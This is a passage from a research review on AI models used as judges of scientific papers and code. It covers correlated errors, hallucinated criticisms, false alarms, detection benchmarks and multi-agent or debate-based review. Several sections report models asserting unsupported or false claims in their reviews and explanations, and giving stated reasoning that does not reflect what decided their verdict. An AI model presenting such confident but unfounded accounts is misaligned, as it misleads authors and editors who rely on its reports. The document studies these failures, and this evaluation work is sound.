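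The results were similar. Pairs of models from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but they still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8%. These figures come from probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With a second kind of probe, different-family pairs again had a lower correlation, but they accepted the same false claim slightly more often than same-family pairs (8.9%, compared with 8.4%). Mixing families could affect written verdicts differently.

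Kohli did use written verdicts, and found that mixing model families helped little. Pairs of models from the same family had a correlation only 0.05 higher than pairs from different families. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. Each model separately judges a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both sentences, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false sentence and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

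### Why do the models agree?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence that models make the same mistakes. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

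In both collections, models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. Models with the same underlying architecture also did so in the larger collection. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often too, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they had the data, architecture. Mistakes in the answer key might explain some of this, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

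Shared training data is one likely cause. Baumann and colleagues argue that models trained on similar data are likely to have the same biases, which would explain why models from different companies make the same errors. Another possible cause is preference tuning, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that a model's programs were less varied than the programs in its training data. Preference-tuned models showed even less variety, and changing the prompt or the randomness setting did not solve the problem.

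They also cite two other studies from 2025 with similar findings. Goel and colleagues found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. Wenger and Kenett found that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other more than different people's do. These studies mostly compare existing models, which differ in data, tuning and ability at once, so it's hard to say how much each factor contributes to the similarity.

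Some agreement between AI reviewers may come from their shared prompt. In the study of *Nature* papers, every model received the same six criteria in the same order of priority and had to list its most important points first. Pairs of criticisms within one AI review matched 13.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for pairs from two different models. Kim and colleagues suggest that each model spreads its points across the paper, but that different models independently pick out the same main concerns. This overlap is not a fault if those concerns are the most important ones, but if the shared prompt caused it, giving each reviewer different instructions might reduce it.

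## How often does the judge assert things that are not so, and why?

Two judges that agree on a criticism can both be wrong about the paper. A false criticism wastes the author's time, and it does more harm if an editor believes it. False alarms can also make people give up on a tool. Liu and Gao cite research in which software developers named false alarms as a main reason for not using static analysers.

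### Kinds of false statement

| False statement | Example | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A fault that does not exist | The judge reports a sign error in a correct equation. | Redo the calculation. |
| "Missing" content that is present | The judge says a paper ignores a known bias, but the methods section corrects for it. | Read the whole paper and its supplements. |
| An invented source or number | The judge cites a paper that nobody wrote, or misreports a result. | Open the source or the table. |
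| A false reason for a right verdict | The judge correctly calls a program unsafe but blames a harmless line. | Check the explanation separately from the verdict. |

Two benchmarks from 2026 divide these errors differently. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) count a claim in a review as a hallucination if the submitted paper contradicts it or does not support it, but they exclude opinions about novelty or importance. They sort hallucinations into nine broad types: errors about numbers, named things, attribution, time, reasoning and meaning in context, plus exaggeration, overgeneralisation and false combinations of facts.

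*TADDLE* (Duan and Li, 2026) lists six defects of AI-written reviews. Three concern truth: misreading the paper, overlooking relevant evidence in it, and making claims about it without support. The others are hostile language, double standards and criticism that gives the author nothing to act on. In one example, a review says a method does not extend to problems with several classes, although the paper's appendix has a section on that.

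Both benchmarks mainly test whether a checker can find these errors, and neither shows how often AI reviewers make them in ordinary use. *HalluPeer* used a model to insert false claims into human-written reviews, and Duan and Li instructed models to write many of the reviews badly.

### How many criticisms scientists found to be wrong

The best evidence on frequency comes from scientists who rated individual criticisms for Kim and colleagues. They rated whether each criticism was correct, then how significant the correct ones were and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column shows the share of criticisms that received the top rating on all three.

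| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct points (0–2) | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

All three models made a larger share of incorrect points than the best human reviewer, and the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Their shares were slightly smaller than the lowest-rated human's, but those differences could be due to chance. The models' correct points were on average more significant than either human's, which is why GPT-5.2 came out ahead of the best human in the last column.

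Between 13.8% and 18.1% of the models' points were therefore "incorrect". This is an upper limit on the share of main points that were hallucinations, because the scientists also gave this rating to unclear points. The rating applied only to the main point of each criticism, so a criticism rated correct could still contain a wrong detail, which these figures would not count.

The number of wrong points in a review also depends on its length. At these rates, an AI review of average length (4.2 points) contains about 0.6 to 0.8 wrong or unclear points. A human review of average length (8.8 points) contains about 0.7 at the best reviewers' rate and 1.8 at the worst reviewers' rate. So an author who receives one of these short AI reviews would have no more false points to rebut than usual.

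The ratings give little reason to suspect that a criticism is invented just because no human reviewer mentions it. Scientists judged as correct 81.8% of the AI points that no human had raised and 84.4% of those that a human had also raised, a difference that could be due to chance.

It is hard to tell whether newer models are more accurate. Kim and colleagues built an automatic version of their test in which an AI model does the rating. It rated 93.8% of GPT-5.4's points as correct, significant and well supported. But GPT-5.2 scored 88.9% on the automatic test and only 60.0% when the scientists rated it, so GPT-5.4's score is probably far too high as well. The order of the models may be more informative than their scores, though the inflation was uneven. Gemini 3.0 Pro's automatic score of 53.4% was close to the scientists' figure.

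### What the scientists objected to

The scientists also left comments, and Kim and colleagues sorted 260 of them into 16 kinds of weakness. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI reviewer did not know what was normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper from CERN for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant to this paper, explaining that the collaboration keeps them internally and that nobody expects authors to publish them.

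That criticism mistakes normal practice for a fault. It invents nothing, so checking it against the paper would not reveal the mistake. Another 46 comments were complaints about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. Kim and colleagues conclude that poor judgement of severity is a bigger problem than factual error.

A further 37 comments described a plain factual error, in which the reviewer said something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine-particle pollution there. The expert pointed to the lines where the authors adjusted the model values to match observations and gave the equation.

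In nine comments, scientists objected that the reviewer relied on evidence published after the manuscript. Such evidence may be real and may even show that the paper is wrong, but the authors could not have known about it. These counts cover only the weaknesses the scientists chose to mention, so they are not rates for each kind of error.

### False alarms in unaltered papers

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms on the unaltered copies of the 30 papers they used for their planted-error tests. A model first picked out the clear claims of error in each review, leaving out tentative points and matters of interpretation. Other models checked the claims about citations and general issues, and software checked the claims about numbers and mathematics. A claim counted as a false alarm only if the check showed it was clearly false.

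Two small open models did badly. The other nine systems all had false-alarm shares below 9% in astrophysics. In machine learning, six of the nine were below 10%, and the other three, all single models with the longest prompt, ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%.

The long prompt did not always raise the share of false alarms. In astrophysics, it raised Claude Opus 4.7's share from 1.0% to 5.2% but lowered GPT-5.5's from 8.7% to 3.4%. In machine learning, it raised the share for all three models, though GPT-5.5 made fewer false alarms in total. GPT-5.5's share rose from 9% (12 of 131 points) with the one-sentence prompt to 13% (9 of 69) with the long one. The long prompt had roughly halved the number of general criticisms, which are seldom wrong.

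Criticisms of the mathematics were much less reliable than the rest. Across the leading models and the systems built on them, 30% of these criticisms were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general criticisms. Criticisms of the mathematics made up half of all the false ones.

GPT-5.5 found more than 70% of the mathematical errors in the planted-error tests, but a reviewer that finds most errors can still easily make more false criticisms than true ones, because most equations in a finished paper are correct. If 1% of the equations are wrong, a reviewer that catches 80% of those and objects to 2% of the correct ones will be wrong in about 71% of its criticisms.

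The 30% and 67% are also less certain than they look. The software that checked the mathematics came from Skepthical, a reviewing system that the same team built and entered in the comparison. No person checked any of the false alarms.

These results are compatible with the scientists' ratings because the two studies counted errors differently. Kim and colleagues, who found that 14% to 18% of AI points were incorrect, counted unclear points as incorrect and included criticisms that depend on judgement. Zubeldia and colleagues, who found rates below 10% for most systems, removed most criticisms that depend on judgement before counting and did not count doubtful cases as false alarms. Suppose a review makes ten points, eight clear claims of error and two matters of interpretation. If one point of each kind is wrong, the first method gives an error rate of 20% and the second gives 12.5%.

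The papers differed too. The scientists rated reviews of *Nature*-family papers, which often came with supplements and code, while the false-alarm study used papers of at most 20 pages. Scientists may also notice mistakes about a field's conventions that both the AI reviewer and an AI checker would make. The scientists' figures are the better guide to how often an AI criticism will be wrong or useless to a specialist.

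### What participants in the AAAI-26 pilot reported

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge in ordinary use. At the AAAI-26 conference, GPT-5 reviewed every main-track paper in five stages, covering the paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run Python code and search the web. It then checked its own draft for unsupported claims and other faults, and revised it. Authors and human reviewers knew which review was the AI's.

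The organisers received 5,834 survey responses about individual reviews, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement about the review | Average for AI reviews minus average for human reviews |
|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| Made technical errors | +0.22 |
| Gave wrong or unhelpful suggestions | +0.11 |
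| Overemphasised minor issues | +0.38 |

Participants therefore thought the AI reviews found more technical errors but also introduced more of their own. This matches the scientists' ratings, in which AI reviewers raised more significant points than the best human reviewers but were wrong more often. "Factual errors and misreadings" was also among the five most common complaints about the pilot in the written comments.

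The survey can't be used to calculate an error rate, because respondents rated whole reviews and nobody checked each claim. Answering was voluntary, and an author may call a criticism an error because it is unwelcome. False statements may have had limited influence on decisions, since only 13.8% of the responding reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

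Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 planted errors. It found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% when the model reviewed each paper with a single prompt. They did not count false alarms in this test, so it is unclear whether the system also made more false claims.

A check of the 1,356 citations in 100 of the AI reviews found no invented references. An automatic checker matched 1,346 to real publications, and the team examined the other ten by hand. Nine were correct, and one named a real paper but gave the wrong place of publication. The model had a search tool and instructions to cite only published work, so this result may not hold for a model that cites from memory. The check also established only that the cited works exist, not that they support what the reviews say about them.

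### Right verdicts with false reasons

A judge's verdict can be correct even when its explanation contains a false statement. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, give an example from a program that manages a cache. One function removes an entry's key from an index but leaves the entry in memory. An outdated comment says that the function removes the entry itself. The program later frees the memory and then reads the entry's name. This is the real fault, known as a use-after-free.

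The model correctly reported a use-after-free, but it relied on the comment and identified an earlier, harmless line as the cause. A developer who followed this explanation could change that line and leave the real fault in place. A second model that checked the explanation also treated the comment as correct.

In October, the team reported how four models judged 64 functions with a use-after-free bug and the repaired version of each. Two security experts then read the models' explanations.

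| Model | Correct verdicts | Right type of flaw named | Both versions called faulty | Responses citing outside knowledge | Responses with unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 16% | 44% | 2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 13% | 33% | 0% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 13% | 42% | 44% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 3% | 58% | 0% | 22% |

The verdicts were not much better than guessing, which would be right half the time, and the explanations were worse. GPT-5.5's figures imply that it called about 69% of the faulty functions faulty, but named the right type of flaw in only 16% of all the faulty functions. So in roughly three quarters of its correct "faulty" verdicts, it pointed to something else. Some of those functions might contain a second, real flaw, but that is unlikely to explain most of these mismatches.

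The unverifiable claims mostly concerned code that the model could not see. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that one function was safe because the operating system always calls it with valid data. This may be true, but nothing in the code it received showed it. The model also often supported a verdict by citing a known security flaw or a bug report, and 61% of these claims were wrong. In one case it cited the same known flaw as the reason for calling both the faulty and the repaired version of a function faulty.

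Hu and colleagues say in their summary that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but their detailed results don't make clear where this figure comes from. For Claude Sonnet 5, false outside claims and unverifiable claims would together affect about 60% of responses if no response contained both. For the other three models, the same sum is below 30%. The experts may also have counted other errors, such as blaming the wrong line, but 60% should not be taken as typical of all four models.

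To address this, the team makes the model fill in a structured record instead of writing freely. The record lists each piece of memory, every operation on it and its state after each step. Software can then check most entries against the code, and a model checks only those that require interpretation. The team reports that this exposed 87% of the reasoning errors that an ordinary LLM judge missed. The team also found flawed reasoning as often behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that the explanation is sound.

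On some code, however, models make few false statements. In a preliminary study, Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat work out step by step what short Python programs would print, and checked 1,257 of its statements. None of the 337 statements about the programs' structure was wrong. Of the statements about what happened when a program ran, such as the value of a variable, 3.0% were wrong for one set of programs and 0.4% for the other.

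The model then judged 30 pairs of faulty and repaired C and C++ functions, and got both verdicts right for only 10 pairs. Liu and Gao read its answers and found that its statements about individual lines were almost always true. Its mistakes were leaving things out and misjudging what the facts meant. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that a judge is most reliable when it describes the material it was given, and least reliable when it has to add outside information or decide what matters.

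### Why judges make false statements

Kalai and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucination partly to training that rewards guessing over admitting doubt. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right would average 0.2 points by guessing and zero by admitting doubt, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead lost one point, guessing would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and admitting doubt would be better.

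The same incentive could lead a judge to state a doubtful criticism as fact, though the evidence from technical review is only indirect. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge in 44% of its responses about code and was usually wrong, while the other three models almost never cited any. A general tendency to guess would not explain this difference by itself, so the details of each model's training or its response to the prompt must also matter.

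Asking a judge for faults may also lead it to report faults that don't exist. The clearest example is the code judges that rejected more correct programs when asked for a repair. The evidence is weaker for paper reviews. When Kim and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit from five points to fifteen, the share of its points that the automatic rater found correct, significant and well supported rose slightly, from 93.8% to 95.5%. GPT-5.4 stopped well short of the new limit instead of padding its reviews.

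Another comparison suggests the opposite. With a limit of five points, Claude Opus 4.7 made 4.7 points per paper, and 71.5% of them met all three standards. In OpenAIReview, a public reviewing service with no such limit, the same model made 18.6 points per paper, and 57.6% met all three. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the longer list may not be the cause of the lower rate. Neither comparison tested a quota, such as a prompt that demands exactly ten faults, which would keep the model from reporting only four if that was all it found.

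Missing information is a better-supported cause. Experts in Hu and colleagues' study found that models made claims about functions they had not seen, whereas deepseek-chat hardly ever made a false statement about short programs it could read in full. Similarly, a reviewer that can't open a cited paper has to rely on memory or leave the citation unchecked.

Giving the reviewer the source can help. Skepthical must retrieve and read the cited papers. In astrophysics it found 46.7% of the planted citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature. These figures measure how many errors reviewers found, not how many false claims they made, so they are only indirect evidence that access to the source reduces false claims. Skepthical also differs from the other systems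 in using several models.

Kim and colleagues think that AI reviewers also call content missing because they lose track of it in long documents, though they did not test this explanation. When an agent has read more text than it can hold at once, it replaces some of that text with a summary, which may leave out the relevant detail. But the average manuscript in their study had about 8,800 words, which a current model can hold easily, and the overlooked correction in the air-pollution paper was in the manuscript itself. This explanation is more plausible when the agent also reads supplements, web pages and code, since the papers came with an average of 297 code files. In other cases, the model may have failed to connect a passage with the criticism it was making.

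Models can also misread a document they have in full. When Biswas and colleagues first tested their system on PDF files alone, GPT-5 misread mathematical notation and the layout of tables, which caused errors in its reviews. They added a second version of each paper with the equations and tables converted into text, but participants still reported misread equations and tables. These misreadings could contribute to the high share of false criticisms about mathematics.

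Finally, a model may reach a verdict by recognising a familiar pattern and then write an explanation that fits. Liu and Gao cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect what determined its answer. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues found that models repeated the same reasoning mistakes on the repaired version of a function, although the repair should have changed the analysis. But a model that misread both versions and based its verdict on that misreading would repeat the same mistakes, so these results don't show whether the verdict or the reasoning came first.

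### Can a model detect false criticisms?

An editor could filter out false statements in reviews if models could reliably spot them. *HalluPeer* tests whether models can do so on reviews from the NeurIPS 2024 conference. In the table, "caught" is the share of altered sentences or reviews that the checker flagged, and "right when flagged" is the share of its flags that were correct.

| Checker | Sentences: caught | Sentences: right when flagged | Whole reviews: caught | Whole reviews: right when flagged |
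|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 70% | 89% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 55% | 22% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 66% | 61% | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained for this task | 89% | 94% | 85% | 96% |

GPT-5.2 did fairly well on single sentences but poorly on whole reviews, where it was right 55% of the time. Flagging every review would have been right about half the time, because about half of the reviews contained inserted errors. GPT-5.2's figures imply that it flagged nearly three quarters of the unaltered reviews.

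Models also struggled to identify the type of error in a sentence. They did best with wrong names and numbers, and worst with exaggeration, errors about time and phrases whose meaning depends on context. Some false alarms occurred when a reviewer repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper and the checker attributed the exaggeration to the reviewer.

Training helped a lot, but part of the gain may come from learning what artificially inserted errors look like. So Lin and colleagues tested the trained model on 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews, in which they had found 20 genuine hallucinations. The model caught all 20, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the model wrongly flagged about 250 of them, and only about one flag in fourteen was right. An editor would still have to check every flag, but that is less work than checking every review.

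Twenty hallucinations in 1,161 reviews is also far below the share of human criticisms that scientists rated incorrect in Kim and colleagues' study. The reviews came from different fields, but much of the difference probably comes from how each study defined an error. Lin and colleagues counted only claims they could check against the paper, while the scientists could also reject a point because it was unclear or showed a misunderstanding of the subject.

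Duan and Li tested detection on 90 reviews that DeepSeek V3.2 had written. Experts had judged 28 of them deficient.

| Checker | Deficient reviews caught (of 28) | Sound reviews wrongly flagged (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 4 |
| GLM 4.7 | 22 | 25 |
| TADDLE | about 21 | about 2 |

DeepSeek V3.2 wrote all the deficient reviews itself but missed more than half of them. GLM 4.7, an open model from another company, caught more but wrongly flagged 40% of the sound reviews. TADDLE, which combines separate checks of facts, constructiveness and tone with a small model trained on the experts' labels, did much better than either. But with only 90 reviews, its lead over the best simpler trained classifier could be due to chance.

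Much of TADDLE's success doesn't come from checking whether claims are true. Removing its check for bias and hostile tone lowered its F1 score from 0.82 to 0.68, while removing its fact-checking step lowered it to 0.74. Turning off its access to outside literature lowered it to 0.69, which Duan and Li take as evidence that some claims can't be checked from the paper alone. But TADDLE used that access only about once in every 20 reviews, which would be four or five times in a set of 90, while accuracy fell by the equivalent of about eight reviews. Unless it searched unusually often on the test reviews, the missing literature can't explain the whole loss.

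## Do several agents judge better than one?

TADDLE, which split its work into separate checks, caught more bad reviews than DeepSeek V3.2 did alone. Many researchers propose dividing other kinds of judging in the same way. If working alone causes models to stick with their first answers, overlook problems and make false claims, a team should do so less often than one model with the same time, tools and budget.

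### Votes, debates and specialists

| Design | How it works | Fault it targets | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent votes | Several judges assess the work without seeing each other's answers, and a fixed rule combines the results. | Hallucination, if the judges' false claims differ. Pooling their written criticisms can also widen coverage. | The judges make the same mistakes. |
| Debate | Judges read and challenge one another's assessments. | First-answer bias, because someone has to argue against the first verdict. | A judge gives in to a wrong objection. |
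| Specialists | Each agent checks one kind of claim, such as citations or equations. | Narrow coverage. Specialists that look up sources or run code can also reduce hallucination. | Each specialist adds its own false alarms. |

Early results made debate look promising. Yu describes ChatEval, a 2023 system in which models with different roles discussed the quality of a reply. Its ratings correlated with human ratings roughly 10–16% better than those from a single prompt, and the benefit shrank when every agent had the same role. DEBATE later added a devil's advocate, and CourtEval added a pair of opposing lawyers. These systems rated summaries and chatbot replies, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. ChatEval's gain may also have come from the extra answers rather than the discussion.

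In code review, a team of agents may have one agent for each aspect of quality, such as security or performance. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) compares this design with a single agent and warns that teams are slower and more complex. It cites earlier work in which too much deliberation sometimes made a team worse than one agent.

### Skepthical against single models

The most detailed comparison for research papers comes from Zubeldia and colleagues, who built the specialist reviewer Skepthical and tested it on their own planted errors. Skepthical works on four parts of a review at once:

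- **General issues:** Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write a report from a checklist, and GPT-5.1 merges the two. GPT-5.4 also reads the paper without a checklist.
- **Mathematics:** One model extracts the main equations, a model from another company checks the extraction, and algebra software tests the equations where it can.
- **Numbers:** Two models from different companies extract statements such as table totals. Python code then checks the statements that both models extracted identically.
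- **Citations:** A model picks up to ten factual claims that rely on other papers, and later up to three more. The system downloads the cited papers, and another model compares each claim with its source.

Under the rule for numbers, a second model can guard against hallucination, because an invented figure reaches the code check only if both models invent it. But the rule also keeps real statements out of the code check when only one model extracts them.

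| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False-alarm share, astrophysics | False-alarm share, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, 5,946-word prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, 471-word prompt | 68.9% | 76.1% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| Claude Code, 5,946-word prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |

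GPT-5.5 with the long prompt was the best single model in both fields. Skepthical beat it by 9.3 points in astrophysics, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 led by 4.4 points, which could be due to chance. Against GPT-5.5 with the shorter prompt, Skepthical led by 1.7 points in astrophysics and 0.6 in machine learning, and either lead could be due to chance.

Skepthical's lead in astrophysics also depended on which models scored the reviews. When the team removed Google's model from the scoring panel and counted ties as misses, its lead over GPT-5.5 with the long prompt fell from 9.3 points to 2.6.

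Skepthical's low share of false alarms may be its more important advantage. With the shorter prompt, GPT-5.5 found about as many errors, but many more of its criticisms were false. However, the comparison may favour Skepthical, because its own mathematics module judged the mathematical criticisms and had probably already filtered out many that it would reject.

Even a clear lead for Skepthical would not show that several agents judge better than one, because it also makes more calls, uses models from three companies and has tools that the single models lack. A Skepthical review cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes, while a single-model review with the long prompt cost $0.55 on average and took about two minutes. The price of one Skepthical review would therefore buy about four single-model reviews. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test an equally expensive group of models from one company,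 and they say they cannot credit the gains to Skepthical's design alone.

### What the tools contribute

Claude Code is a single agent with tools, so it helps to separate the effect of tools from the effect of using several agents. The table compares it with the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, reviewing each paper in one call without tools.

| Claude Opus 4.7 | Astrophysics, one-sentence prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, one-sentence prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
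|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| With tools (Claude Code) | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

The long prompt raised Claude Code's detection by 32 points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning. Without tools, the long prompt still raised detection by 17 points in astrophysics and 28 in machine learning, so much of the gain came from better instructions. Tools helped only when the prompt was long, adding about 8 points in astrophysics, mainly on numbers and equations. In machine learning, where the papers had fewer equations, tools made a 1-point difference, which could be chance.

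An agent may not use a tool it is offered, so requiring its use can make a difference. In astrophysics, Skepthical had to download the cited papers, while Claude Code could do so but never did. Skepthical led by 20 points on citation errors. In machine learning, Skepthical found 53.3% of these errors and Claude Code 60.0%, a difference that could be chance.

The main reason again seems to be that the models know the machine-learning literature better. With the long prompt, the three single models together found 16.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning. More of the machine-learning errors could be caught from general knowledge, but after adjusting for this, Zubeldia and colleagues estimate that the models would still have found 39.6%, which leaves about three quarters of the gap. Requiring retrieval is therefore most useful in fields that the model knows less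 well. This doesn't take several agents, since a program could make one model read each cited paper in turn.

The team also looked at which parts of Skepthical's astrophysics reviews identified the errors. The citation section identified 11 of the 21 citation errors that Skepthical found. Without those 11, Skepthical would have found 10 of the 45 planted citation errors (22%), the same share as GPT-5.5 with the one-sentence prompt, though the general report may have caught some of the 11 as well. The section on numbers identified 27 of 36 errors, but the mathematics section identified only 7 of 31. The models that read the whole paper found most of the mathematical errors, so specialisation seems to have contributed less there. Claude made these attributions in a single pass, and they don't show what would happen if the team removed a module.

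Specialist agents can also miss errors. When Skepthical's citation and number sections missed one, it was mainly because they had never selected the statement for checking. Dividing the work widens coverage only if some agent selects the right claims.

Yu describes another single agent with tools, which judged AI coding agents on 55 software tasks by inspecting their intermediate steps. In one comparison, its decisions differed from the majority of human judges 0.3% of the time, while a model that saw only the final output differed 31% of the time. Access to the evidence may explain that gap. The result doesn't support multi-agent evaluation, though it can appear to, because only one agent did the judging.

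### One careful reader or a team

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of agents with a single model that reads more carefully. The researchers planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics, and used 24 of the papers for their main results.

The team-based system, "coarse", has one agent for the whole paper and others for its sections. It checks proofs in mathematical papers through an adversarial exchange, and an editing step shortens the list of comments. OpenAIReview uses one model throughout. It reads one passage at a time, compares it with neighbouring passages and a running summary of definitions, equations and claims, and merges duplicate comments at the end. The third method is a single prompt asking for every problem in the paper.

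| Model | One prompt | 'coarse (several agents) | OpenAIReview (one model, passage by passage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | not tested | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 20.7% | 55.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.4% | 12.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31.4% | 18.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 12.3% | 33.0% |

Having several agents did not guarantee wider coverage. Coarse, which uses several, found fewer errors than one plain prompt with all four models that ran both. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to Coarse reporting only the five to ten comments it ranks as most important. That is probably only part of the reason, because the plain prompt's lists can also be short. In another of their tests, on conference papers, it averaged just 3.7 comments with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

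OpenAIReview improves on the plain prompt without using a second opinion. With GPT-5.5, it found 83.3% of false claims, compared with 67.0% for the plain prompt, but did hardly any better on small changes to equations (47.3% and 45.8%). Its running summary would help most with errors that a reader can spot only by remembering an earlier section. OpenAIReview also makes many more model calls and averaged 19 comments per paper in the test on conference papers, so its lead wasn't measured at equal computation either. The team that reported these results also runs OpenAIReview as a public service, so it has an interest in the outcome.

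Dividing one model's work into stages isn't always necessary. When Teo and colleagues combined their reviewer's three prompts into one, it performed about as well and cost roughly two thirds less.

### When judges discuss a verdict

In a debate, each judge is exposed to the other's biases as well as its objections. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on pairs of chatbot replies in *Judging with Many Minds*. One model scored both replies. A critic, encouraged to disagree, then criticized the verdict and gave its own, and the first model could revise its scores. This continued for three rounds.

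The team measured four biases by making a change that should not affect the verdict and counting how often the verdict stayed the same. They swapped the replies, lengthened one of them, told the judges that most people preferred one, or asked for separate reasoning first. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same after a swap on 480 pairs.

| Judge | Critic | Before debate | After one round | After three rounds |
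|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4% | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Model altered to ignore order | 79.3% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Model altered to ignore order | 81.4% | 80.2% | 82.1% |

In the ordinary debates, consistency dropped after the first round and did not recover. The same happened with the other three biases. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies the judges' biases.

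Some of the drop may be random. The measure doesn't subtract verdicts that would have changed on a plain repeat, and a debate gives the judge more chances to change its verdict. Extra randomness would also lower consistency for all four biases. But it would not easily explain the last two rows, where the debates were just as long and consistency held up or improved. More likely, an ordinary critic's response depends on the order of the replies, and the judge then adopts some of the critic's preference. This also fits the latitude experiment, in which models gave too much weight to disagreement.

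A different arrangement avoided most of the damage. Several models judged the replies separately, and a "meta-judge" read their verdicts and either chose one or wrote its own. On average, this lowered consistency by no more than about two points compared with a single judge. With all four models in the pool and GPT-4o-mini as meta-judge, consistency after swapping the replies' order increased, from 79.3% to 85.4% on a second set of pairs. The critic altered to ignore order made little difference here, and the meta-judge did not favor that critic's verdicts.

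These experiments measured consistency, not accuracy, and used models that are now old. They also didn't test whether debate reduces attachment to a first answer. If a judge gives up a correct verdict because a critic was instructed to disagree, it is no longer attached to its first answer, but it isn't judging any better. A fresh judge that never sees the first verdict can't be attached to it, so avoiding that attachment doesn't require debate.

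Kim and Torr call the wider danger an echo chamber, in which discussion strengthens the mistakes that similar models share. Instead of debate, they combine several versions of one model, each with its internal activity shifted by a different amount. On factual questions, this method matched or beat debate with a fraction of the computation.

### Comparisons at equal cost

A debate among three agents over three rounds produces nine answers, so a fair test compares it with a majority vote over nine separate answers from one model. If the vote does equally well, the agents gained nothing by reading each other's arguments.

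*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) ran this test on small models in September. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school mathematics, 6.6 on general knowledge and 5.7 on common-sense questions, but it had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers. In a separate test with mixed teams, average accuracy rose from 84.6% with one round to 87.2% with two, then stayed flat through the fifth.

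Other studies had mostly similar results. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), voting alone raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 72.1% to 76.9%, and the study concludes that most of the gains credited to debate come from voting. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate only slightly beat voting on average. Debate corrected some answers that voting got wrong but spoiled others that voting got right.

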